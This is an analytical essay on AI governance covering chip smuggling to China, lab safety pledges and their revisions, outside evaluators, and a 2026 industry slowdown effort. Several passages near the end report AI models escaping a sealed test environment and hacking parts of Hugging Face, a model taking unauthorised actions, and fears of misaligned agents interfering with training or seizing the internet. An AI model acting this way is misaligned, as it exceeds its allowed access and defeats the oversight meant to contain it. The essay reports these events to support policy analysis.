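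Smaller providers probably matter more than their share suggests. A new neocloud with large debts and half-empty data centres has more reason to accept a doubtful customer than Amazon does. Nvidia's earlier 50% limit suggests some smaller providers rented much of their capacity to Chinese companies, which was legal at the time. However, a small provider can't supply enough chips for a frontier training run, so the most worrying providers are medium-sized, with tens of thousands of chips and few other customers.

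Even a large seller with a lot to lose can miss a disguised order. In 2024 TechInsights found a part made by TSMC in one of Huawei's AI processors, although TSMC had not been allowed to supply Huawei since 2020. The order had apparently come through another Chinese chip designer. CSIS later estimated that Huawei had obtained more than two million such parts, enough for about a million of its newer processors, which use two each. The November rule also addresses this route. Chip factories already had to presume that certain advanced designs were restricted AI chips, and the rule gives designers in many countries fewer ways to prove otherwise.

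### Evidence of smuggling

Estimates of chip smuggling vary widely because nobody can count the chips directly. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

A more recent estimate is much higher. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, conclude that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would power between 750,000 and a million chips.

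Nanos and colleagues draw part of their evidence from trade statistics. China records imports by where the goods were made, and Taiwan records exports by where it ships them. A server that goes from Taiwan to China through Malaysia therefore counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports to China. The category includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell, but those from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, a price that only AI servers reach. The group puts the value visible in public statistics at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, that would be about 220,000 chips.

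The trade figures are good evidence that something large is happening, but weaker evidence of its exact size. The 1.5-gigawatt figure also relies on private data that outsiders can't check. Nanos and colleagues believe the largest source is re-exports from the United States, which the Southeast Asian figures would miss.

Prosecutions show how smugglers move some of the chips. On 8 December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Its members had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. Trump approved H200 sales to China that same day. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with ties to the server maker Super Micro over a much larger scheme, and alleged that they had set up dummy servers to fool inspectors. Location verification would be most useful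 in a case like that, because a dummy server could not send the cryptographically signed reply that the check requires.

Huang's position has changed as the evidence has grown. In May 2025 he said there was no evidence of any diversion. He first acknowledged that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced chips to China at the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled," he said (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls and blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026).

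Both claims could be true, because Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers, who sell to distributors and data centres, and a chip can change hands several times after a proper check. But if Nvidia can follow the law while hundreds of thousands of chips are diverted, the law requires too little of it.

The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether American companies could handle such technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, asked why the government had let Nvidia put profits first. The committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December, so its investigation now covers both Nvidia, which wants the licences, and the department that issues them.

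### Two bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on controlled chips before export. Exporters would have to report any chip that turned up in the wrong place or with the wrong user. Today a single careless reseller can let a chip be diverted. Under the bill, a few chip designers, all but one or two of them American, would do much of the checking.

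The main objection to compulsory tracking is that buyers may distrust the chips. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged tracking and remote shut-off functions in the H20 chip, which Nvidia denied having installed. Compulsory tracking would give Chinese officials a stronger argument for buying from Huawei. It might also worry customers in countries that the US government does not want to exclude.

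The AI OVERWATCH Act would make the licensing decision harder to reverse. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 2 in January 2026. The Commerce Department would have to tell Congress before licensing advanced chips for China, and Congress would have 30 days to block the sale, as it can with arms exports. The bill would also impose a two-year ban on sales of chips more powerful than the H200.

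Giving Congress a say over each licence would probably slow sales like the one Trump approved in December 2025, but it wouldn't always stop them. Congress would have to pass a resolution to block a licence, and the president could veto it. The sale could then go ahead unless two thirds of both houses voted to override the veto. The two-year ban would be harder to avoid, because repealing it would take a new law.

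In early December 2026, Congress was still arguing over which chip measures to put in the annual defence bill. Nanos and colleagues also expect progress on the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January. The act would write the power to control remote access into law, so less of the November rule would be open to challenge in court.

### Supply from Huawei

Licensing works only as long as China can't get comparable chips elsewhere, and Huawei is the most likely alternative supplier. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main AI processor, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. On paper, each is about four fifths as fast as an H100, so the planned output equals about 480,000 H100s. The smallest of the five large American labs was already using more than that in December 2025.

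AEI estimates that China's chipmaking machines could print millions of high-end chips in 2026, so Huawei might do better than that plan. But each processor would also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes almost entirely from South Korean and American companies.

In November 2026 Epoch AI compared Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest for AI, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Horinger had about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Epoch AI attributes China's shortfall to chips rather than energy, because China has plenty of electricity but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more power for the same work. The comparison covers only two sites, and China could have more capacity spread across smaller ones. Even so, the gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that Huawei can already replace Nvidia.

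Smuggled chips may therefore matter as much to China as Huawei's own production. If Nanos and colleagues are right, the chips that have leaked into China provide more computing power than all the chips Huawei planned to make in 2026. Better enforcement would then achieve a lot now, but less each year as Huawei's output grows.

### Buying time or speeding up substitution

Supporters of the controls argue that every chip withheld now slows Chinese AI development during an important period. Opponents, including Nvidia, argue that a ban gives Huawei a protected market, along with the revenue and software developers it needs to improve. Both effects can be real, so the two sides partly disagree about when the second outweighs the first.

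Suppose, with invented figures, that China makes the equivalent of 0.5 million H100s this year. Without controls, it would import 2 million more every year, and its own production would grow by 50% a year. With controls, it would import none, but its production would grow by 80% a year because Chinese companies would have to buy locally.

| Years from now | New supply with controls (millions) | New supply without controls (millions) |
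|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 17.0 | 7.7 |

The controls reduce China's yearly supply of chips until the fourth year, when it becomes larger than it would have been without them. The total number of chips China has acquired doesn't pass the level without controls until the sixth year. If the controls raise growth only from 50% to 55%, yearly supply doesn't pass that level until the seventh year. These dates would be even later if imports grew over time, as demand for AI chips has.

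The effect on growth therefore matters most, and it is probably fairly small at present. A lack of advanced machines and memory seems to limit Huawei's production more than a lack of customers does. If Huawei can already sell all the processors it makes, a ban on Nvidia's chips won't help it make many more this year. The Chinese government also discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 when they were free to, so allowing sales doesn't reliably weaken the push for domestic chips.

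This argument depends on the controls on chipmaking tools and memory, which require cooperation from the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. If those controls failed, Huawei could use a protected market to increase its output much faster.

Nvidia's point about software is harder to answer with production figures. Most AI developers use Nvidia's programming tools, and those who learn Huawei's may not switch back. Losing them would probably cost Nvidia sales for many years and could reduce the US government's leverage over a future generation of Chinese labs. This matters less to someone who expects the decisive period in AI development to come within three or four years.

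Frequent reversals are hard to defend on either view. The four-month H20 restriction withheld relatively few chips, but it showed Chinese buyers that the supply could stop again without warning. They would therefore have reason to invest in Huawei's chips even while Nvidia's were available.

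## Judging safety pledges that labs make alone or sign together

A lab can adopt or drop its own safety rule without anyone's agreement. How much more reliable a pledge becomes when several labs sign it depends on the kind of duty they accept. Publishing a report on a model's risks is a parallel duty, which each lab can carry out whatever its rivals do. Matching a rival's safeguards is a conditional duty that lapses if the rival is careless.

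### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would need. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Apart from a clause for extreme emergencies, the promise did not depend on what other labs did.

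The second version, in October 2024, kept the promise but added an exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a less careful developer passed a dangerous capability threshold first, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the total risk.

Anthropic reviewed its own compliance at the same time. Anthropic (2026) lists four small lapses from the first year. For example, the company finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. It concluded that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six. In May 2025, eight days before first applying its next security standard to a new model, it narrowed the standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. Both changes may have been sensible, but Anthropic was judging its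 own compliance and rewriting the rules it had to follow.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the unconditional promise to pause, which had lasted 29 months. The policy now lists the measures Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, and separately gives more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

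The first group is still substantial. Anthropic will maintain or improve its protections against misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons. It will publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which are targets rather than firm commitments. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met one goal in October 2026, nearly three months early, by building an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons.

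### Was it a broken commitment?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine in February 2026 that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training models. He did not think unilateral commitments made sense while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic argues at greater length in its new policy that the danger to society depends on all developers together, so if one paused while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. It also argues that the lab that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models.

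Anthropic gave other reasons when it announced the change. Tests of dangerous abilities had often produced ambiguous results, which made it hard to persuade others that a threshold was close. Governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped. It also doubted that a single company could meet the security requirements for the highest capability levels.

Critics thought Anthropic was abandoning its most important promise just as keeping it might become expensive. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints about the company by Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode. Calvin objected that Anthropic had given up its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it could not show that the risks were under control. He also complained that a separate compliance document, which Anthropic wrote to supplement the policy, had no binding provisions on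 models it used internally.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company needed flexibility. He pointed to other decisions that had cost it money, such as strict biological safeguards and a refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Those decisions are evidence that Anthropic will give up money for safety, but not that it would have accepted the much larger loss from a pause.

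Anthropic changed the policy openly and through its own procedure, and the policy says that the situation Anthropic feared had "not yet arisen", so the company didn't break a rule that was in force. But a promise to pause is useful mainly because others expect the company to keep it even when doing so would hurt the company. Employees who joined because of the promise, or rivals who were considering matching it, had good reason to feel misled.

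Kaplan's argument also depends on how rivals would react to a pause. In Gan's model of three equal labs, described earlier, a lab that slowed down unilaterally achieved 27% of the risk reduction of a common rule, because its rivals slowed down a little too. If they had sped up instead, the benefit could have disappeared. Nobody has good evidence on which reaction is more likely, so the case for dropping the promise seems weaker than Kaplan suggested, though still reasonable.

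One lab's policy can also have effects that outlast it. GovAI notes that company frameworks like this became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the EU. Those laws wouldn't change if Anthropic rewrote its own policy, which it can do whenever its board agrees.

### What Anthropic promises if rivals do or do not match it

Appendix A of the policy contains Anthropic's remaining promises about competitors. Two of these promises use the term "highly capable" for models that could replace or greatly speed up the work of top research teams.

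| Scenario | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | It will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong case that the risk is contained | It will match or exceed those competitors' overall safety, and delay until it can |
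| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | It will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay |

Neither promise to delay covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all about to have highly capable models, and one rival has strong safeguards while the other has almost none. The first promise doesn't apply because Anthropic has no clear lead, and the second applies only if every competitor has good safeguards. Anthropic might have to copy an easy safety improvement from the careful rival, but it could keep training and releasing models.

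A single careless lab is therefore enough to release Anthropic from its duty to delay. If there were five close rivals, each with an independent 80% chance of providing strong evidence of its safety, there would be only a 33% chance that all five did so. Labs also keep much of their safety work secret, so Anthropic may not be able to tell whether even a careful rival's safeguards are good, and without strong evidence the promise doesn't bind.

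Anthropic also decides when a model counts as highly capable. In version 3.0 the test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In July 2026, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced this with two alternatives. A model qualifies if it could fully replace Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled and automation is a plausible reason. The second condition isn't met if AI tools are only making up for a slowdown from other causes. The threshold is hard to define, as Anthropic admits, but each revision also changes the point at which the company might have to delay.

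In the uncovered case, Anthropic still has to explain its decisions. If it goes ahead partly because rivals are creating similar risks, it must compare its safeguards with theirs in its Risk Report and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must both approve the report. These requirements apply whatever competitors do, though they wouldn't stop a dangerous model.

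Since April 2026 the policy has also made clear that Anthropic may pause in circumstances the appendix doesn't cover, and the July version says Anthropic "would strongly consider" doing so. In November it paused the general release of new advanced models, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A lab can evidently do more than it has promised, but its rivals can't plan around that choice because the lab is free to reverse it.

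### Similar clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also reserved the right to respond to less careful competitors, OpenAI in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework and DeepMind in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic's October 2024 exception, which version 3.0 replaced, is included for comparison.

| Policy | When the lab may adjust | What it must still do |
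|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Another developer passes, or is about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, check that it doesn't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than that developer |
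| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other relevant developers do not adopt similar protocols | No specific steps |

OpenAI's clause is the most demanding of the three. It applies only after a rival has released a dangerous system, whereas Anthropic could have acted on a forecast, and it limits how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 10, OpenAI is at 8, and a rival releases a dangerous system with a score of 3. OpenAI could lower its score to 4 but not to 2. If every other lab had the same clause, they might all end up just above 3. The least careful release would then determine the level of safeguards across the industry, as with the weakest-link goods described earlier.

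DeepMind's clause is looser. DeepMind reasons that its protocols protect society only if other developers provide similar protection, and that its own adoption may depend on whether they do. The clause doesn't specify how many other developers must adopt similar protocols or how DeepMind would announce a change, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether DeepMind had kept its promise.

### How conditional promises unravel

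The order in which labs leave can matter as much as the number. Suppose five labs keep strong safeguards, but each insists on a certain amount of company:

| Lab | Number of other labs that must keep their safeguards |
|---|---|
| A | 4 |
| B | 3 |
| C | 2 |
| D | 1 |
| E | 0 |

While all five labs take part, every condition is met. If A, the most demanding lab, leaves, B still has the three partners it needs, so nobody else follows. But if E, which set no conditions, leaves, perhaps after a takeover, A has only three partners and leaves too. B then has two, which is not enough, and its exit leaves C with one. C leaves next, and D, now alone, gives up as well.

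The same chain can also spread safeguards. If no lab has them, E adopts them first, followed by D, C, B and A. Amodei has long called this a "race to the top", and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes one way it works. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then become more interested in the practice.

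Some outside evidence suggests that one lab's safety policy can lead others to adopt their own. OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework three months after Anthropic's policy, and DeepMind published its framework in May 2024. But the British government had asked labs for such policies before its AI safety summit in November 2023, so the other labs were not responding to Anthropic alone.

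Anthropic's original promise to pause put it close to E's position, and version 3.0 moved it towards the middle of the table. If E starts to require even one other lab to join it, the group can still survive once it exists, but no lab has a reason to go first. This is a drawback of making promises conditional, and Kaplan's argument about the futility of pausing alone doesn't address it. But Anthropic's original promise may never have been as unconditional as it looked. If Anthropic would have abandoned a pause after a few difficult months, a more modest promise that it keeps is more useful to the other labs.

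Parallel duties don't have this problem. If one of five labs stops publishing Risk Reports, people still learn just as much about the other four. The lab that stops may gain a little by keeping its secrets, and that could tempt others, but its exit doesn't release them from their own duty to publish.

### Joint pledges from 2023 to 2025

The three main joint pledges before the 2026 accord consisted mostly of parallel duties.

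| Pledge | Who signed | Who did not | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven firms at first, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI; 16 by July 2024 | xAI and all Chinese developers | None specific to the pledge |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 firms at first, including xAI and China's Zhipu; later 20 | DeepSeek and Alibaba, among others | None |
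| EU code of practice, July 2025 | More than two dozen firms, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI; xAI signed one chapter of three | Meta, and the leading Chinese developers | EU regulators, under a law that also covers firms that did not sign |

In the White House commitments, firms promised to have their own staff and outsiders test models before release, protect unreleased model weights, report on their models' abilities and limits, and share information about risks. They made four other promises, including ones to mark AI-generated content and research social harms. In the United States, a consumer protection agency could in theory treat a broken public promise as deception, but the commitments had no inspectors or penalties of their own.

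*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 firms on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. Firms scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17%. Eleven firms got zero, so the other five averaged about 54%.

These scores measure disclosure, so they probably understate what some firms did, since companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. But if outsiders can't tell whether a firm has kept a promise, other signatories can't tell either, and the promise gives them little reason to keep their own. The wide spread of scores suggests that poor compliance by some firms did not lead all the others to comply poorly. OpenAI's testing remained useful even if a firm near the bottom of the ranking did almost none.

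The Seoul commitments came closer to restraining the firms that signed them. Each signatory agreed to define levels of severe risk that it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below those levels. It also agreed to publish a safety framework by the February 2025 AI summit in Paris. But each firm chose its own risk levels, so it could comply by setting them high.

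In March 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, counted 12 of the 20 signatories as having published safety policies. xAI had produced only a draft by the Paris summit, missed its own May 2025 deadline for a final version, and published it in August. That month, 60 British members of parliament accused Google of breaking the pledge by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it was keeping its commitments. No other signatory withdrew over these disputes, as one would expect when no company's duties depend on what the others do. The promise not to build a model that is too dangerous has had no clear public test, because no signatory has announced that one of its models crossed the level of risk it had defined as intolerable.

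The EU code, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, gives developers a recognised way to show that they are complying with the EU's AI Act. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Both companies were still bound by the Act and had to find another way to comply where they hadn't signed, which removed much of the gain from staying out.

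Compliance with the code's safety chapter is harder for outsiders to score than compliance with the White House commitments, because signatories send their safety frameworks and model reports to the EU's AI Office and may publish only summaries. The AI Office should therefore know more than the public, which makes its judgement hard to check.

### The 2026 White House accord

President Trump and representatives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The list does not include Microsoft or Amazon, which both signed the 2023 commitments, or any Chinese developer.

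Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reproduces the key passages of the text. Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. They must "implement robust internal controls to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models". The controls cover risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and must keep models from hacking other systems in unintended ways.
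2. They must "empower an internal team" to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. They must "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator to carry out independent assessments" of the same controls.
4. They must put an "independent committee of the board of directors" in charge of overseeing all this work. The teams and auditors report to the committee, which has to make sure that the company fixes any problems they find.

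The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although it leaves open turning the measures into law. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, similarly summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and self-police.

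All four layers are duties that each company carries out separately. If Meta dismissed its auditor, Google's auditor would be just as useful. The accord could therefore survive an exit better than a slowdown could, but partly because it requires so little. Unlike the Seoul commitments, it sets no level of danger at which a company must stop. In Barrett's treaty models, described earlier, large stable agreements likewise often achieve little.

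The third layer also lets the company choose its auditor and, judging by the published passages, decide how much the auditor sees and whether anyone else reads the results. A brief test of a finished model and a year of access to the company's internal systems might both count.

Two months is too short to measure compliance, but four of the six signatories had already accepted some outside scrutiny. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. The other two, xAI and Nvidia, did not take part, so the third layer may require a bigger change from them.

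### Embedded evaluators as a test case

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier lab give a team of outsiders lasting access similar to an employee's. These embedded evaluators would check whether the lab was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Anthropic promised to start without waiting for anyone else, so its commitment did not depend on other labs making the same one.

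Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why ordinary testing isn't enough. Outside testers have usually seen only the finished model, shortly before its release. But a lab may use a model internally long before that, and a misaligned one could interfere with the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on company procedures that an evaluator can't check by looking only at the model, such as whether monitoring covers every place where the company runs it.

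Anthropic began giving METR this access in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR had six evaluators there and that Anthropic could not veto publication of their conclusions.

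Outside review apparently led Anthropic to revise the text of its February Risk Report. METR (2026) reviewed the report's section on the dangers of automating AI research, then published an updated review that anticipated changes to the public version.

The first results of the closer arrangement were mixed. METR writes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic allowed METR to disclose the removal, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

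The reason for the redactions is plausible, since a detailed account of how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its research would help its competitors. But readers still have to trust METR's judgement because they can't check it. Although Anthropic can't veto the verdict, it has a great deal of control over the evidence, and METR was unsure how to interpret much of what it saw.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued before the access began that the arrangement would not constrain Anthropic. Gyges thinks METR has too few staff, and METR acknowledges that some of them have strong social ties to people at AI companies. It also works from a research centre that hosts some lab employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to recuse itself. Above all, Anthropic can end the access whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss its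 government supervisors.

Gyges is right that METR lacks authority, since it can't stop a training run or demand a document. But the arrangement could still deter some bad decisions, because METR can publish its conclusions and Anthropic would be embarrassed to expel evaluators who had just criticised it. The deterrent would be weaker if METR softened its conclusions to keep its access. Having several evaluators helps, because Anthropic would find it harder to replace them all with friendlier ones, and none would be the only source of outside information.

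The accord requires an outside evaluator but not an embedded one, so the other signatories can comply without matching Anthropic. The early 2026 pilot shows that Google, Meta and OpenAI will open their internal models to METR for about a month, which is well short of giving a permanent team an employee's access. Apollo Research said in September that it had taken steps towards becoming an embedded evaluator, which would need a lab's agreement. If embedding spread, staffing could become a problem, because six evaluators at each of the accord's six signatories would make 36, and few people have the necessary experience.

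METR's work at Anthropic would be just as useful as a check on Anthropic if the other labs never followed, but it would do much less for promises that depend on rivals. Appendix A requires strong evidence about every close competitor's safeguards, which evaluators inside Anthropic can't supply. Evaluators inside all the leading labs could, even if they published only their conclusions. Until the other labs let evaluators in, they can learn more about Anthropic's safety than Anthropic can learn about theirs.

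## Judging a joint slowdown: the 2026 attempt and antitrust law

Unlike most of the pledges described so far, a joint slowdown would limit how fast each lab could develop AI. In 2026, the heads of four labs supported the idea and two labs paused some of their work, but US antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to promise each other a slowdown.

### From a staff statement to separate pauses

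In early June, Anthropic said the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause AI development, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments must ultimately make the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Anthropic's essay also said the company "expected" to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too, as quoted in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026). That is close to a conditional commitment, though an expectation is weaker than a promise.

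In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that automated AI research could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. It said every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and senior safety staff at Google. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

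The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI, but it didn't commit anyone to using them. One signatory, John Schulman of the lab Thinking Machines, added that labs should start designing such tools before the government got involved.

Accidents and test results led to the first pauses. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI models escaped from a sealed test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its unreleased model Astra. Its Preparedness Framework required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing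 cyber capabilities* (2026).

On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many other Astra jobs were waiting for more secure computing environments. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which added about 20% to the cost of running the monitored models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any of its development over safety concerns.

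Anthropic responded that its own guardrails prevented behaviour that might require such a pause. Two weeks later it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, after two incidents reported in late July. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, called Anthropic the second leading lab to reveal a pause. So Meta, Google and SpaceXAI had announced none by early September, although every major lab had reported cyber incidents.

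### Amodei's proposal and the response

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the whole industry slow down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could be able to take over the internet. Under the plan, labs would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe and let outsiders confirm that it was.

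The plan had three steps. The first was embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to without waiting for others. The second, the coalition lever, was for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The third was coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of the second step were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

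Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who lead SpaceXAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, expressed support the same day. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Amodei and Altman differed over the law. Amodei wanted the US government to mediate talks between labs, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026).

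The White House was hostile. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dared the labs to slow down without waiting for the government. Trump rejected the calls for regulation and called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy".

Altman described proposals for pacing to OpenAI's staff in October, but customers would hardly have noticed a slowdown that autumn. Meta introduced Muse Wonder, then its most capable model line, on 12 October. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. The companies didn't break any promise by releasing these models, since pacing as Amodei defined it allows progress to continue. But the releases show how hard it would be for an outsider to tell from an industry's products whether it is pacing itself.

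On 30 November Amodei published the second essay, which set out five principles for legislation and announced two measures Anthropic would take by itself. Amodei again called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

### Fourteen days, six weeks and ninety days

The first of Anthropic's measures is a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that imposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days on every frontier lab and lets an agency lengthen it. Anthropic's own wait is roughly a sixth to a quarter as long.

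Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company delayed the start for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident forced the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because US labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

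Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how much difference each measure would make:

| Measure | Who follows it | Median estimate of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Every frontier lab, if Congress passes a law | About 2 months for full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months for automation of nearly all white-collar work |
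| Wait of 14 days | Anthropic, as an experiment | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks for the same milestones, if adopted throughout the period of rapid progress |
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Anthropic, once | 2 to 3 days for the arrival of dangerous capabilities |

The pretraining delay has the smallest estimated effect because Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff can use those weeks to improve the training method, so a run started in January may be better than one started in November. Lifland thinks the model underestimates the effect a little, and all the estimates are very uncertain. The estimate for the 60-to-90-day wait is on the high side because it assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model.

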